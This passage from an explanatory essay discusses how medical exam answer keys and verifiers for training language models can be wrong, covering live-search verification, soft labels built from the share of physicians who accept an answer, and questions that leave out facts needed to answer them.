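Live searches like those of Baichuan-M3's verifier are clearly worthwhile for drug labels and treatment advice, but the audit of exam keys found far more wrong and ambiguous answers than outdated ones. Searching can also introduce errors. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B evidence against its unanimous answers, it abandoned up to 28.3% of the correct ones. A verifier with the same weakness could penalize true claims because of an irrelevant or lower-quality document.

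When physicians really disagree, an answer key can record the split. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the whole range of verdicts instead of reducing it to one. If seven of ten physicians accept an answer, its correctness reward could be 0.7 instead of 1, and a proper scoring rule would then favor a stated confidence of 70%, instead of the 100% it would favor with a majority label. That confidence would estimate the share of physicians who would accept the answer, which is useful to know but isn't the same as the chance that the answer is right.

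Labels that reflect disagreement among physicians require more than the usual two physicians per case. If 70% of physicians would accept an answer, two chosen at random both accept it 49% of the time and both reject it 9% of the time, so the label shows no disagreement in 58% of such cases. Borgohain and Mariathas didn't train a model on labels that reflect disagreement, so the benefit for training is untested.

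Recording the split is also a mistake when physicians disagree because the question leaves out a fact. For the apixaban patient, six votes for 5 mg and four for 2.5 mg would mostly reflect different guesses about weight and creatinine. It would be better to add those facts to the question, or to use a reference answer that asks for them.
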